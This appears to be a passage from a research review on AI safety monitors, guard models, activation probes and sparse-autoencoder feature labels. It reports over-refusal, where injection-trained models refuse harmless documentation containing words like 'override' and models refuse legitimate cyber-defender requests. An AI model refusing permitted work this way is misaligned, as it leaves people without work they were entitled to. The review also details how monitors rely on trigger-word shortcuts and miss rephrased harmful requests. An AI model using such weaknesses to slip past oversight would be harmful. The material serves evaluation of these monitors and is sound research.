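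An entailment model could not distinguish claims that came from memory from other claims. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to a model answering from memory choosing a citation that agrees with its answer. That would explain a failure on ordinary passages, but not on the altered ones used in this test. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, none of the passages cited for claims from memory contained the original value. The entailment model apparently overlooked a wrong value in an otherwise matching passage, much as embeddings do.

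### Removing a passage

The direct way to measure a passage's effect is to remove it. If C is the set of retrieved passages and y is the model's answer, the effect of passage d is

effect(d) = log p(y | C) − log p(y | C without d).

*The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) uses a test of this kind because resemblance is misleading here. The retrieved passages and the answer all concern the question, so they tend to resemble one another whether or not the model used the passages. The program needs only one run of the model per passage, because it computes the probability of the existing answer rather than generating a new one. Many passages still require many runs, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few are enough to approximate all the effects.

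The documents an answer cites may not be the ones whose removal changes it. *ProvenAI* (2026) examined an answer that correctly said the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality and cited the right documents. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or its citations. Some of those changes may have resulted from altering the prompt at all, rather than from losing the document's content. Removing an irrelevant passage of the same length would be a useful control.

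Duplicate passages cause the same problem here as duplicate training documents. Suppose two passages state the same fact, and the answer has a probability of 0.9 if either is present and 0.3 if both are missing. Removing only one changes nothing, so each has a measured effect of zero. Removing both lowers the log probability by ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. ContextCite, a method that Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes many random combinations of passages and fits a linear model to the results, as *Tokengeist* (2026) explains. If each passage is present half the time, the other is missing in half of the comparisons, and an ordinary linear fit to the log probability gives each passage an effect of about 0.55. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) argues that repeated facts also undermine citation tests that accept only one source as correct.

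A passage can also have little effect because the model already learned the fact in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, found that four removal-based methods, including ContextCite, ranked passages considerably differently after fine-tuning taught the model the same information. They regard this as a failure because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its high score. But if the model would have given the same answer without the passage, a low score is an accurate estimate of its effect. A reader who wants evidence for the answer needs a different measure from a developer who wants to know where the answer came from.

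Low scores are poor evidence that an answer came from memory. In the experiment with false values, removing single passages identified claims made from memory with an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.67. Comparing the probability of the disputed word with and without all the passages worked better, at about 0.79. Abbas and colleagues conclude that even this comparison is too inaccurate to act on, because it measures what the model could have answered without the passages rather than what it relied on.

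Removing a passage can't show whether its influence was allowed. In Xiao's quotation tasks, deleting the record would have changed the reply, because the agent could no longer have quoted it. A monitor flagging every reply that depended on a retrieved record would therefore raise the same false alarms as DonkeyRail. Measuring a reply's effect on later agents should avoid these false alarms, since a harmless quotation shouldn't change what those agents do. But it requires running more agents on each reply before sending it, and someone still has to decide which effects are allowed.

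## Monitors that respond to trigger words and topics

DonkeyRail compares wording by design. Two other common kinds of monitor learn from labelled examples. Guard models, such as WildGuard, classify requests and replies as safe or unsafe, and probes read the activations of the model they monitor. Either could in principle learn what makes a request harmful, but training only rewards it for separating harmful examples from harmless ones. If the two groups differ in vocabulary or topic, a monitor can do well by detecting that difference.

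### How a word becomes a shortcut

Most guard models read a text and predict a single token, "safe" or "unsafe". In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue that this encourages shortcuts because the training loss depends only on that token. Any feature that predicts the label lowers the loss, and training does not reward the model for considering the rest of the text.

A probe computes

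p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

from the activations h at one layer, where σ is the same function as in DonkeyRail's formula. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels. The activations also reflect a text's subject, its phrasing and its position in the conversation, and w can draw on any of these. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a probe for production use that averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one token with a spuriously high score can't flag a whole text. Averaging would not help if the probe treated an entire topic as harmful.

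The effect of an unbalanced word is easiest to see in naive Bayes, a classifier that only counts words or n-grams. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, its score for a text is

score = Σ ln [P(t | harmful) / P(t | harmless)],

where the sum runs over the words t of the text. Suppose that "bypass" occurs in 10% of the harmful training examples and 0.1% of the harmless ones. The word then adds ln 100, or 4.6, to the score, and with nothing else to go on the classifier gives a 99% probability of harm. Now suppose that a software company uses this classifier, that 1% of its harmless requests contain the word, and that one request in 100 is harmful. Only about 9% of the requests containing "bypass" are then harmful.

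### Probes compared with word counts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes do more than this. They trained probes on the activations of seven open models, using one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless requests for each probe. On held-out requests from the same collections, the probes were more than 98% accurate. Naive Bayes classifiers using short n-grams scored 84–100%, mostly above 95%, so vocabulary alone was nearly enough to tell the two collections apart. This doesn't prove that the probes relied on vocabulary, because a perfect judge of harm would also have scored close to 100%.

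The probes did much worse on other collections. They correctly passed 79–95% of the harmless requests in Dolly, but recognised at most 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 43% of those in AdvBench. One probe flagged 10% of the Dolly requests and none of the HarmBench ones. Lowering its threshold to catch harmful requests would therefore have caused even more false alarms.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes wrongly flagged 63–92% of these cleaned requests as harmful. GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned requests without changing their content, and the table shows the share that the probes wrongly flagged before and after rephrasing. The harmless training examples for these probes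 came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the probes were about 99% accurate on the original requests.

| Test set | Model | False alarms, cleaned | False alarms, cleaned and rephrased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| | Qwen2.5 14B | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| HarmBench | Gemma 3 4B | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 79.0% | 2.0% |
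| | Qwen2.5 14B | 63.5% | 0% |

The last step is the best evidence that phrasing caused the false alarms, because the phrasing changed while the content stayed harmless. Rephrasing may also have made some awkward sentences more natural, which could explain part of the recovery. Other types of classifier did no better on the cleaned requests.

The probes also responded to individual words. XSTest is a set of prompts in which harmless questions contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The probes flagged 40–80% of these questions.

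When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether requests were safe, 96–100% of the answers were correct. They conclude that the models can recognise harm and that the probes fail to use this ability. But the comparison covers only the original collections, not the cleaned requests that the probes had misclassified.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) applies a similar idea to probes by adding an instruction to classify the request before the probe reads the activations. This consistently improved detection on benchmarks not used to train the probe. Even an instruction with an empty criterion improved the ranking of requests, and naming the real criterion also improved precision at low false positive rates.

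### Alarming words under both labels

If a probe learns shortcuts from its training data, data without those shortcuts should produce a better probe. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, whose harmful questions, such as "How can I kill a person?", contain the same alarming words as its harmless ones. Tsatsos tested each probe on question types missing from its training data. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC, so they must have used something that the text-only classifiers could not pick up.

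Tsatsos also tested the probes on 2,474 prompts from other sources, where they outscored the text-only classifiers by 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the model. The probes flagged 29–42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are harmless. Balancing the words in the training data therefore helped, but the probes still responded partly to whether a prompt sounded harmful.

### Guard models and harmless text

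A test of attacks and ordinary harmless text can hide this problem, because the harmless text contains few suspicious words. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) explains that a detector can look strong on such a test while blocking many realistic requests. The NotInject benchmark addresses this with prompts that are all harmless but contain words typical of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI system in material that it reads. Lek and colleagues ran eight guard models on it and counted false positives according to how many trigger words the prompts contained.

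| Guard model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each group contains only 113 prompts, so Qwen3Guard's 3.5% is four prompts. Only Granite Guardian had a large increase in false alarms, from two to 12. Most of these models were built to detect harmful content in general, so they may rely less on words such as "ignore" than a dedicated injection detector does.

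False positive rates were higher on PHTest, whose harmless prompts contain violent or unsafe-looking words, such as "how to kill a mosquito". WildGuard flagged 23% of them, the largest Qwen3Guard 20% and Llama Guard 3 5%. The largest ShieldGemma flagged 2%, but it missed so many harmful texts on other benchmarks that its low rate is weak evidence that it can tell harmless prompts from harmful ones.

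LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues developed, scores a text x by

s(x) = log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe).

LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and compares how well it can fill them in when the text is labeled unsafe and when it is labeled safe. Every hidden word counts toward the score, so "mosquito" can offset "kill". LLaDA-Guard flagged 12% of the PHTest prompts, and its average detection score on the other benchmarks was about the same as WildGuard's. The formula can't fully explain the PHTest result, because naive Bayes uses the same comparison. Unlike LLaDA-Guard, though, naive Bayes scores each word without considering its context.

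Topic can also mislead a guard model. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe request and then with an unsafe one. A guard that judges only the reply should give the same verdict both times. With the unsafe request, the share of replies classified as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It changed by less than one point for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which use separate instructions for judging requests and replies.

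### Refusing to override a timeout

Some developers fine-tune the agent itself to ignore injected instructions instead of using a separate monitor. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) examined models trained with two such methods, StruQ and SecAlign. They note that the attacks in such training data often contain words like "ignore" and "override", while few of the harmless examples do. They gave the models 61 harmless pieces of technical documentation containing such words, and a StruQ model refused one that explained how to "override default timeout values".

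| Model | Refused, general documentation | Refused, security documentation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 21 of 30 | 22 of 31 |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 1 of 30 | 14 of 31 |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 2 of 30 | 20 of 31 |

The SecAlign models accepted most trigger words in general documentation but often refused them next to security terms, for example in advice to "bypass certificate validation in development environments". The untrained versions refused none. The shortcut the trained models use apparently depends on both the trigger word and the topic.

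These rates don't estimate how often the models would refuse ordinary documentation, since Li and Zhao selected the samples to expose this failure. The StruQ result may instead reflect damage from training that is unrelated to trigger words, since the same model's first action was malformed 69% of the time on ordinary agent tasks. A direct test would be to replace "override" with "change" and check whether the model still refuses.

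### Refused requests from cyber defenders

People who defend computer systems have to discuss attacks. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from a US college competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 30.5% for requests containing one of 11 words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% for the rest. It was highest, at 43.8%, for requests about making systems more secure.

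Saying that the work was authorised didn't reduce refusals. The models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others.

Campbell and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. Embeddings of the requests predicted refusals with an AUC of 0.827, while the listed words and signs of authorisation together scored 0.572. Among the ten nearest neighbours of a refused request in embedding space, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% for other requests. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models respond to how similar a request's meaning is to that of harmful requests, and not to keywords alone.

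The gap between the two scores exaggerates the difference. The refusal rates imply that only about 5% of the requests contained a listed word. These made up about 13% of the refused requests and 4% of the accepted ones, which gives an AUC of

½ · (1 + 0.13 − 0.04) ≈ 0.54.

A word can nearly triple the risk of refusal and still predict few refusals overall, because most refused requests don't contain it. Embeddings also reflect wording, so a classifier that used every word in the requests would have been a fairer comparison than a list of 11 words.

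The exact rates are uncertain too. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. In a sample of 200 replies, they classified 50% as refusals this way, while human annotators classified 35% as refusals. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

Still, a better measure of meaning wouldn't solve the defenders' problem. A defender and an attacker may both ask how a piece of malware survives a restart. Their questions mean the same thing but differ in intent, which the text may not show, just as a reply may not show whether company policy allows it. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) says activation probes detect risk but can't assess context. It cites similar results on regulatory compliance, where probes and guard models often detected broad signs of a violation but failed to apply a given rule to the case.

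### Topic-matched negatives

Where the request does show what the user wants, developers can add harmless training examples on the same topics as the harmful ones, so that the topic no longer predicts the label. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested this on monitors for agents that open web pages. Each request gave the agent a web address and a task, and the monitor had to flag harmful requests before the agent opened the page.

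The original harmless examples were the harmful requests with neutral phrases in place of the topic and action. Probes separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on six models. A classifier that saw only short character sequences from the request scored 0.97 to 0.98.

Nawal and colleagues then had GPT-4o write 296 harmless requests on the harmful topics, with protective, educational or fact-checking goals. For instance, a harmless match for a request to write a phishing email might ask how to recognise one. The original probes flagged 91–100% of these harmless requests. With the threshold reset to allow 5% false positives, they caught only 19–86% of the harmful requests, depending on the model. After retraining with the new examples, they caught 98.7–100% at the same false positive rate, and the text-only classifier caught 98.4–99.4%.

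Changing the training data therefore made a large difference, while access to the activations made almost none. The text-only result also suggests that the new examples were easy to recognise. One language model wrote all of them, so they may share phrasing that both classifiers learned as a new shortcut. Nawal and colleagues acknowledge that their requests follow fixed templates and that they have not tested the monitors on real traffic, where even a 5% false positive rate can be a problem. If 100 of every 10,000 requests were harmful, the monitor would catch about 98 of them and raise 495 false alarms.

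Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested matched examples more thoroughly. They trained probes on six open models to detect when an agent had just read an injected instruction. In the standard data, the harmless examples come from other moments in the same attacked conversations. Seven numbers describing only the position in the conversation and the length of the text were enough to score an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98.

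They added two kinds of harmless example. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" contains a harmless notice formatted like an attack. They also tested the probes on harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. None of the probes had been trained on these instructions. The table shows the median share of each kind that the probes flagged.

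| Training data | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| With both | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Clean twins hardly reduced the false alarms on look-alikes, so a developer has to anticipate each shortcut and supply examples where it fails. But false alarms on harmless instructions also fell by more than two thirds, so some of the benefit extended to a kind of text the developers had not included.

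The full training set, which also included some extra attack examples, did not reduce detection overall. With thresholds that flagged 1% of normal material, the probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% for the same classifier trained on the standard data. Some of this detection may depend on another shortcut, because the attacks in each simulated application reuse the same account number or email address. In applications left out of training, which share none of these details with the training data, false alarms stayed low and the median detection rate was 82%, compared with 69% for the standard data. Results there varied widely between models. The same training data also improved a filter that uses only the text.

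## Labelling internal features by the text that activates them

To train a probe or build a persona vector, researchers choose a concept and look for it in a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead produces thousands of unnamed features, which researchers usually label by reading the text that activates them. If a feature responds to a word that often accompanies a concept, its label may name the concept instead of the word. Even a label that accurately describes the activating text may not describe how the feature affects the model's output.

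### The usual labelling procedure

For the activations x at one layer, an SAE computes a strength fᵢ for each feature i and uses these strengths to rebuild x:

fᵢ = s(eᵢ · x + bᵢ), and x ≈ c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ.

The function s sets most of the strengths to zero on any given token. The encoder vector eᵢ determines when the feature is active, and the decoder vector dᵢ is what the feature then adds to the activations.

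*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) traces the standard labelling procedure to work on individual neurons by Steven Bills and colleagues in 2023. A program runs the model on a large body of text and collects the passages that activate the feature most, often with a few that activate it less. A language model then writes a short description of what the passages have in common. To score the description, a language model can use it to predict how active the feature will be on each token of new text. In the version that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used, the language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more strongly on average.

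In 2021, before this procedure was automatic, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that such descriptions can depend on the choice of text. In BERT, the sentences that most activated a neuron could suggest a clear theme in one dataset and a different theme in another. Most datasets cover only a narrow range of possible sentences, so the top sentences may share a theme because of the dataset rather than the neuron.

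### What a label score leaves out

Both ways of scoring a description use only the strength fᵢ, which doesn't depend on the decoder vector. If we swapped the decoder vectors of two features, one active on text about birds and the other on text about tax, each would still be active on the same passages, so both labels would keep their scores. But turning up the "bird" feature would now push the model towards writing about tax.

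Gur-Arieh and colleagues give a real example of such a mismatch. One feature is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model more likely to write about war. The feature may be related to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A label based only on the activating passages would omit the connection to war.

The same problem arises when researchers choose features by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that activation statistics generally can't determine what an intervention will do. Suppose two activations always have the same value on ordinary text, and the model's output depends only on the second. A probe on the first predicts the output perfectly, but changing the first has no effect. Testing on more ordinary text wouldn't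 reveal this, because the two activations never differ there.

Someone with access to the model can use gradients instead. If F is the log probability of an answer, switching off feature i at one token changes F by about

−fᵢ (dᵢ · ∇F),

where ∇F is the gradient of F with respect to the activations there. This estimate includes the decoder vector and the sensitivity of the later layers, both of which the activation statistics leave out.

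In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that a statistical method ranked first for this task barely changed that probability. Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

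Guo and colleagues' larger comparison covers four models. Among features whose removal had any effect, the gradient estimate predicted the direction of the effect correctly 91–97% of the time, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe. The probe does worse than guessing partly because it reads only the last token, so it often predicts no change when a feature is active elsewhere in the prompt. Guo and colleagues counted these predictions as wrong. They also checked how often each method would have picked the feature with the largest steering effect from a list of candidates. The gradient estimate did so in 16 of 28 cases, the statistical ranking in three and the probe in one.

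### Candidate reasoning features

Several studies have reported SAE features that represent reasoning, usually after comparing a model's activations on worked solutions with its activations on other text. But worked solutions also contain characteristic words, such as "wait", "but" and "let". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether features chosen this way respond to the reasoning or to the words.

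They sampled 1,000 texts from each of two collections of written-out reasoning and 1,000 from a general corpus, and cut the texts into pieces of 64 tokens. For each feature, they recorded its highest activation in each piece and computed

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / standard deviation.

In each configuration (a model, a layer and a reasoning collection), the 100 features with the highest d became candidates. Their average d was between 0.68 and 1.04, so a typical candidate's activation was nearly one standard deviation higher on reasoning text.

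One of the collections is all difficult maths problems, while the general corpus is mostly ordinary web text. The comparison therefore doesn't separate reasoning from subject, genre or word choice.

Next, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which each candidate was most active. They inserted three of these tokens into ordinary text, at the start, at scattered positions or in place of other words. They also inserted short sequences, and tokens with the words that usually precede them. They measured the change in activation with the same d and classified each feature by its strongest response to any insertion. The table combines the results for 14 configurations from three models.

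| Effect of the inserted tokens | Share of 1,400 candidates |
| --- | --- |
| Large (d of at least 0.8) | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% |
| Negligible | 26% |

Ma and colleagues report that inserted tokens activated 45–90% of the candidate features, depending on the configuration. Those percentages include features with small effects, which are weak evidence that a feature mainly detects words. But the average effect ranged from 0.52 to 1.47 across configurations, so inserting a few words often raised a feature's activation about as much as replacing web text with reasoning did.

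Gemini 3 Pro generated possible counterexamples for 248 of the candidate features that had not responded to inserted tokens. For each feature, it proposed a pattern the feature might detect, then wrote text that contained the pattern but no reasoning. It also paraphrased the reasoning passages that had activated the feature most. Text without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half the feature's highest activation on the original passages. A paraphrase counted against the feature if it produced less than 5% of that highest activation.

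None of the 248 features passed, and Gemini 3 Pro classified 236 of them with high confidence as responding to something other than reasoning. Many responded to phrases that open an explanation, such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

The insertion test is good evidence about what activates these features, because only the words changed, but it doesn't show that a feature responds to nothing else. A feature could be active both on the word "wait" and on a change of mind that isn't put into words, and Ma and colleagues ran the paraphrase test only on features that had not responded to inserted tokens.

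The search for counterexamples was also a demanding test. Gemini 3 Pro had up to ten rounds, used the activations as feedback, and could stop after finding three counterexamples of each kind. Even a fairly reliable detector would probably fail a few times under such a search. An error rate on a fixed set of hard examples would better measure how useful a feature is. It would also help to run the same search on a feature whose meaning nobody disputes, to check that a feature can pass.

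### Steering and the defence of reasoning features

The best argument for reasoning features comes from steering, or adding a multiple of a feature's decoder vector to the activations while the model writes. Earlier studies found that steering with these features made a model's reasoning longer and its answers more confident. Ma and colleagues reply that a detector for the word "wait" could have the same effect, because amplifying it would make the model write "wait" more often and so change the style of what follows.

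In a small steering test, Ma and colleagues added each of three top-ranked features to Gemma 3 12B at twice the feature's maximum strength. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, but two of these scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The steering probably damaged the model's ability to answer at all, so the test provides little evidence about whether the features take part in reasoning at their normal strength.

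Andrey Galichin, the first author of one of the earlier reasoning-feature studies, later co-wrote a more sceptical paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). It compares trained SAEs with versions whose features are partly random, much as Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps on randomised networks. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on automated label quality, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAEs, and 0.73 on a test of causal editing, compared with 0.72. These results suggest that good scores are easy to get on label quality and on some intervention tests. They don't rebut the criticism of reasoning features.

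### Why sparsity may favour a verbal cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to find cue words. They represent the activations on a reasoning text as

h = a v₁ + b g,

where v₁ is a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait", and g is a random vector spread over k − 1 other directions. The random part stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and the order of the steps. Its expected squared length is 1, however many directions it covers.

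An SAE has to reconstruct h while keeping its features sparse. One common way to enforce this is to add a penalty of λ times the sum of the feature strengths. If the directions are at right angles to one another, each coordinate hⱼ can be treated separately by choosing zⱼ to minimise

(hⱼ − zⱼ)² + λ|zⱼ|.

The solution moves each coordinate towards zero by λ/2, and sets it to exactly zero if it was smaller than that.

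Suppose that a and b are both 1, that λ is 0.4 and that the varied part covers 100 directions. The cue and the varied part then start with the same expected squared length. The cue's coordinate shrinks from 1 to 0.8, which preserves 64% of its squared length. The coordinates of the varied part have a typical size of only 0.1, so about 95% of them fall below the cutoff of 0.2 and disappear. Only about 1% of the varied part's squared length survives. Ma and colleagues prove a general upper bound on the surviving amount,

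b² √(2/π) exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b).

This gives 5.4% for 100 directions and less than 0.01% for 400.

The result assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If a language model used one direction whenever it checked an earlier step, regardless of wording, that direction would behave like v₁ and the SAE would keep it. The theoretical model therefore explains how an SAE could miss a behaviour that varies in many directions at once, but it doesn't show that reasoning is such a behaviour. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how real SAEs train.

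### Reward and complete solutions

Researchers can also label a feature as tracking the quality of a text when it tracks the format. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) tried to find features of good reasoning without labelling any text by hand. They trained an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B's activations on 1,000 solutions that had earned a high reward in reinforcement learning and 1,000 that had earned a low one.

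A small set of features separated the groups well, with a silhouette score of 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that the groups overlap. With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. Nagilla and colleagues had chosen the small set because its features separated the same solutions, so a high score was expected.

The solutions also differed in form. In the high-reward group, 99% contained a boxed final answer and all closed the reasoning section, compared with 69% and 83% in the low-reward group. A classifier using only the solutions' words separated the groups with an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out solutions. A classifier using only length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether there was a boxed answer had an AUC of 0.70, though this varied a lot between splits of the data.

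Nagilla and colleagues conclude that most of the separation reflects whether a solution was complete. Their controls make this likely, but as with probes, a text classifier's success doesn't prove that the features respond to the same cues. They ran no intervention. Deleting the boxed answer from good solutions and measuring the features again would test this directly, as would comparing only complete solutions that earned different rewards.

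An SAE trained on general text, without reward information, didn't separate the groups. This shows that not every SAE would find the distinction, but training one on any similar set of solutions might have been enough. Nagilla and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

### Labels based on output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to describe a feature by its effects. VocabProj multiplies the feature's decoder vector by the model's output matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. A language model then writes a label from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tokens. TokenChange amplifies the feature while the model processes 32 short random passages, and uses the tokens whose scores change the most. VocabProj takes much less compute because it needs only one matrix multiplication, but it ignores everything that later layers do with the feature, whereas TokenChange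 measures the effect of intervening on the feature as the model runs.

To test whether a label described a feature's effects, that feature and two random ones were amplified while the model wrote short texts. A language model then chose which of the three sets of texts matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. For SAE features in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, it chose correctly 49% of the time with labels from activating passages, 55% with labels from TokenChange and 57% with labels from VocabProj. On the usual test, which measures how well a label describes what activates the feature, combining activating passages with output tokens raised the score from about 57% to 67%. The best combinations beat each method used alone on both tests.

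The improvement is moderate, and even VocabProj's labels failed to identify the right texts in more than 40% of cases. Labels from activating text are also often a reasonable guide. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label for 100 features and found that 41% of the pairs were similar, while 13% had no clear relation. In the rest, one label was more general than the other or the two described different aspects of the same feature. The comparison included only labels that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among features in general.

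Output-based labels can also help with "dead" features, which never activate on the text researchers have searched. In some SAEs for Gemma 2, up to 29% of features are dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts from the output tokens and activated 62% of the dead features they sampled from the main stream, but only 9% of those from the feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts consisted of the marker that begins a text followed by a single token.

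### Labels read from weights

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses no activating text. Like VocabProj, it compares a feature's decoder vector with the output matrix to find the tokens the feature promotes. It also compares the encoder vector with the model's input embeddings to find the tokens that should activate the feature.

Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its ten highest-ranked tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if a few tokens stand out clearly from the rest of the vocabulary. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models met this definition for output tokens. The exact share means little because it depends on the cutoffs, which they set at the median values for one layer after inspecting features at several layers. The label "semantic" can also mislead, since one feature that qualified promotes "ex", "Ex", "EX"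 and "exc", which share letters but not a meaning.

To check the labels, the researchers switched off 100 semantic features per layer and measured the change in the score of each feature's top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features active at the same position. In late layers, the method nearly guarantees this result, because the output matrix used to label a feature also converts the feature's contribution into the token's score. The experiment does show that later computation rarely cancels the effect.

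Other features affect attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different tokens. Attention compares a "query" from one token with a "key" from each earlier one. Liu and Deng used the weights of the next layer to predict which features would strongly affect these comparisons, then switched those features off. Switching off a feature predicted to affect queries typically changed attention at least 43 times as much as switching off a matched feature. For features predicted to affect keys, the change was typically 9 to 37 times as large. A feature like this may have no natural label in words, but the usual procedure would still give it a label.

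*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains features more directly from their weights. It inserts a feature's decoder vector into a language model's activations and fine-tunes the later layers to write an explanation of the feature. The trained model can also explain features from other SAEs and, with a small adapter, from other language models. However, its explanations may not describe the features' effects. If the explanations used for training came from activating text, the model could learn to reproduce their mistakes.

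### Testing labels with similar sentences

Developers can also improve labels derived from activating text by testing them on harder examples. A label such as "medical advice" will easily pass a test if the comparison sentences are about sport. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) uses similarity to find sentences that are close to the activating ones but don't activate the feature. If the label also fits those sentences, it is too broad. The paper also divides an explanation into parts, so that it can cover a feature with several unrelated meanings.

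This is a good use of similarity because similarity only selects the test cases, and the feature's activation determines the result. It resembles adding harmless requests on harmful topics to a monitor's training data. But it still tests only when the feature is active, so a label could pass without describing the feature's effects.

### Features tied to one word

A feature that responds to a word may still be important. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that are active almost exclusively on one word and its variants. The right label for such a feature is the word itself, which the standard automated labels contained in 64% of cases for GPT-2.

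Cho and colleagues switched off single-word features in 208 layers, counting each combination of model and SAE separately. In 178 of those layers, this lowered the word's output score significantly more than switching off other features of similar strength did.

The effects were often small. The word's score changed by an average of −0.52 for features tied to numbers and −0.06 for those tied to ordinary nouns. If the other tokens' scores stay the same, these changes reduce the odds of the word by about 41% and 6%. The features therefore contribute to predicting the word, but calling most of them "causally necessary" overstates their effect.

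The features' role also depended on their depth. Removing a feature in a late layer mainly changed the output directly, and this direct effect was 13 to 30 times as large as in early layers. Removing one in an early layer disrupted the layers that followed. Cho and colleagues measured the chance that the word would come next at positions where the feature was active. In an early layer, the word has often just appeared at those positions, which may partly explain the small effect on the output there.

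Showing that a supposed reasoning feature detects the word "wait" corrects its label, but the feature may still affect the model's reasoning. The model might well use "wait" in its own text as a signal to check an earlier step. Testing this would require switching the feature off while the model solves problems, then comparing its corrections and its use of "wait" with those of the unchanged model.

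### What interventions can get wrong

Steering can push activations far outside their normal range. Guo and colleagues found that their gradient estimates matched the effects of small steering steps almost exactly, and usually still predicted the direction of the effect when they steered by a feature's maximum observed activation. At five times that strength, the actual effect differed from the estimate by more than half in most cases. Effects produced by such strong steering may reveal little about what the feature does in ordinary use.

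Even a small steering change may move the activations in a direction that ordinary text never moves them. Guo and colleagues report that almost all of a typical steering change lay outside the range of variation in their evaluation prompts. But each group contained at most 11 prompts, whose activations can vary in no more than ten independent directions out of thousands. With more prompts, some of the steering directions might turn out to be common in ordinary text.

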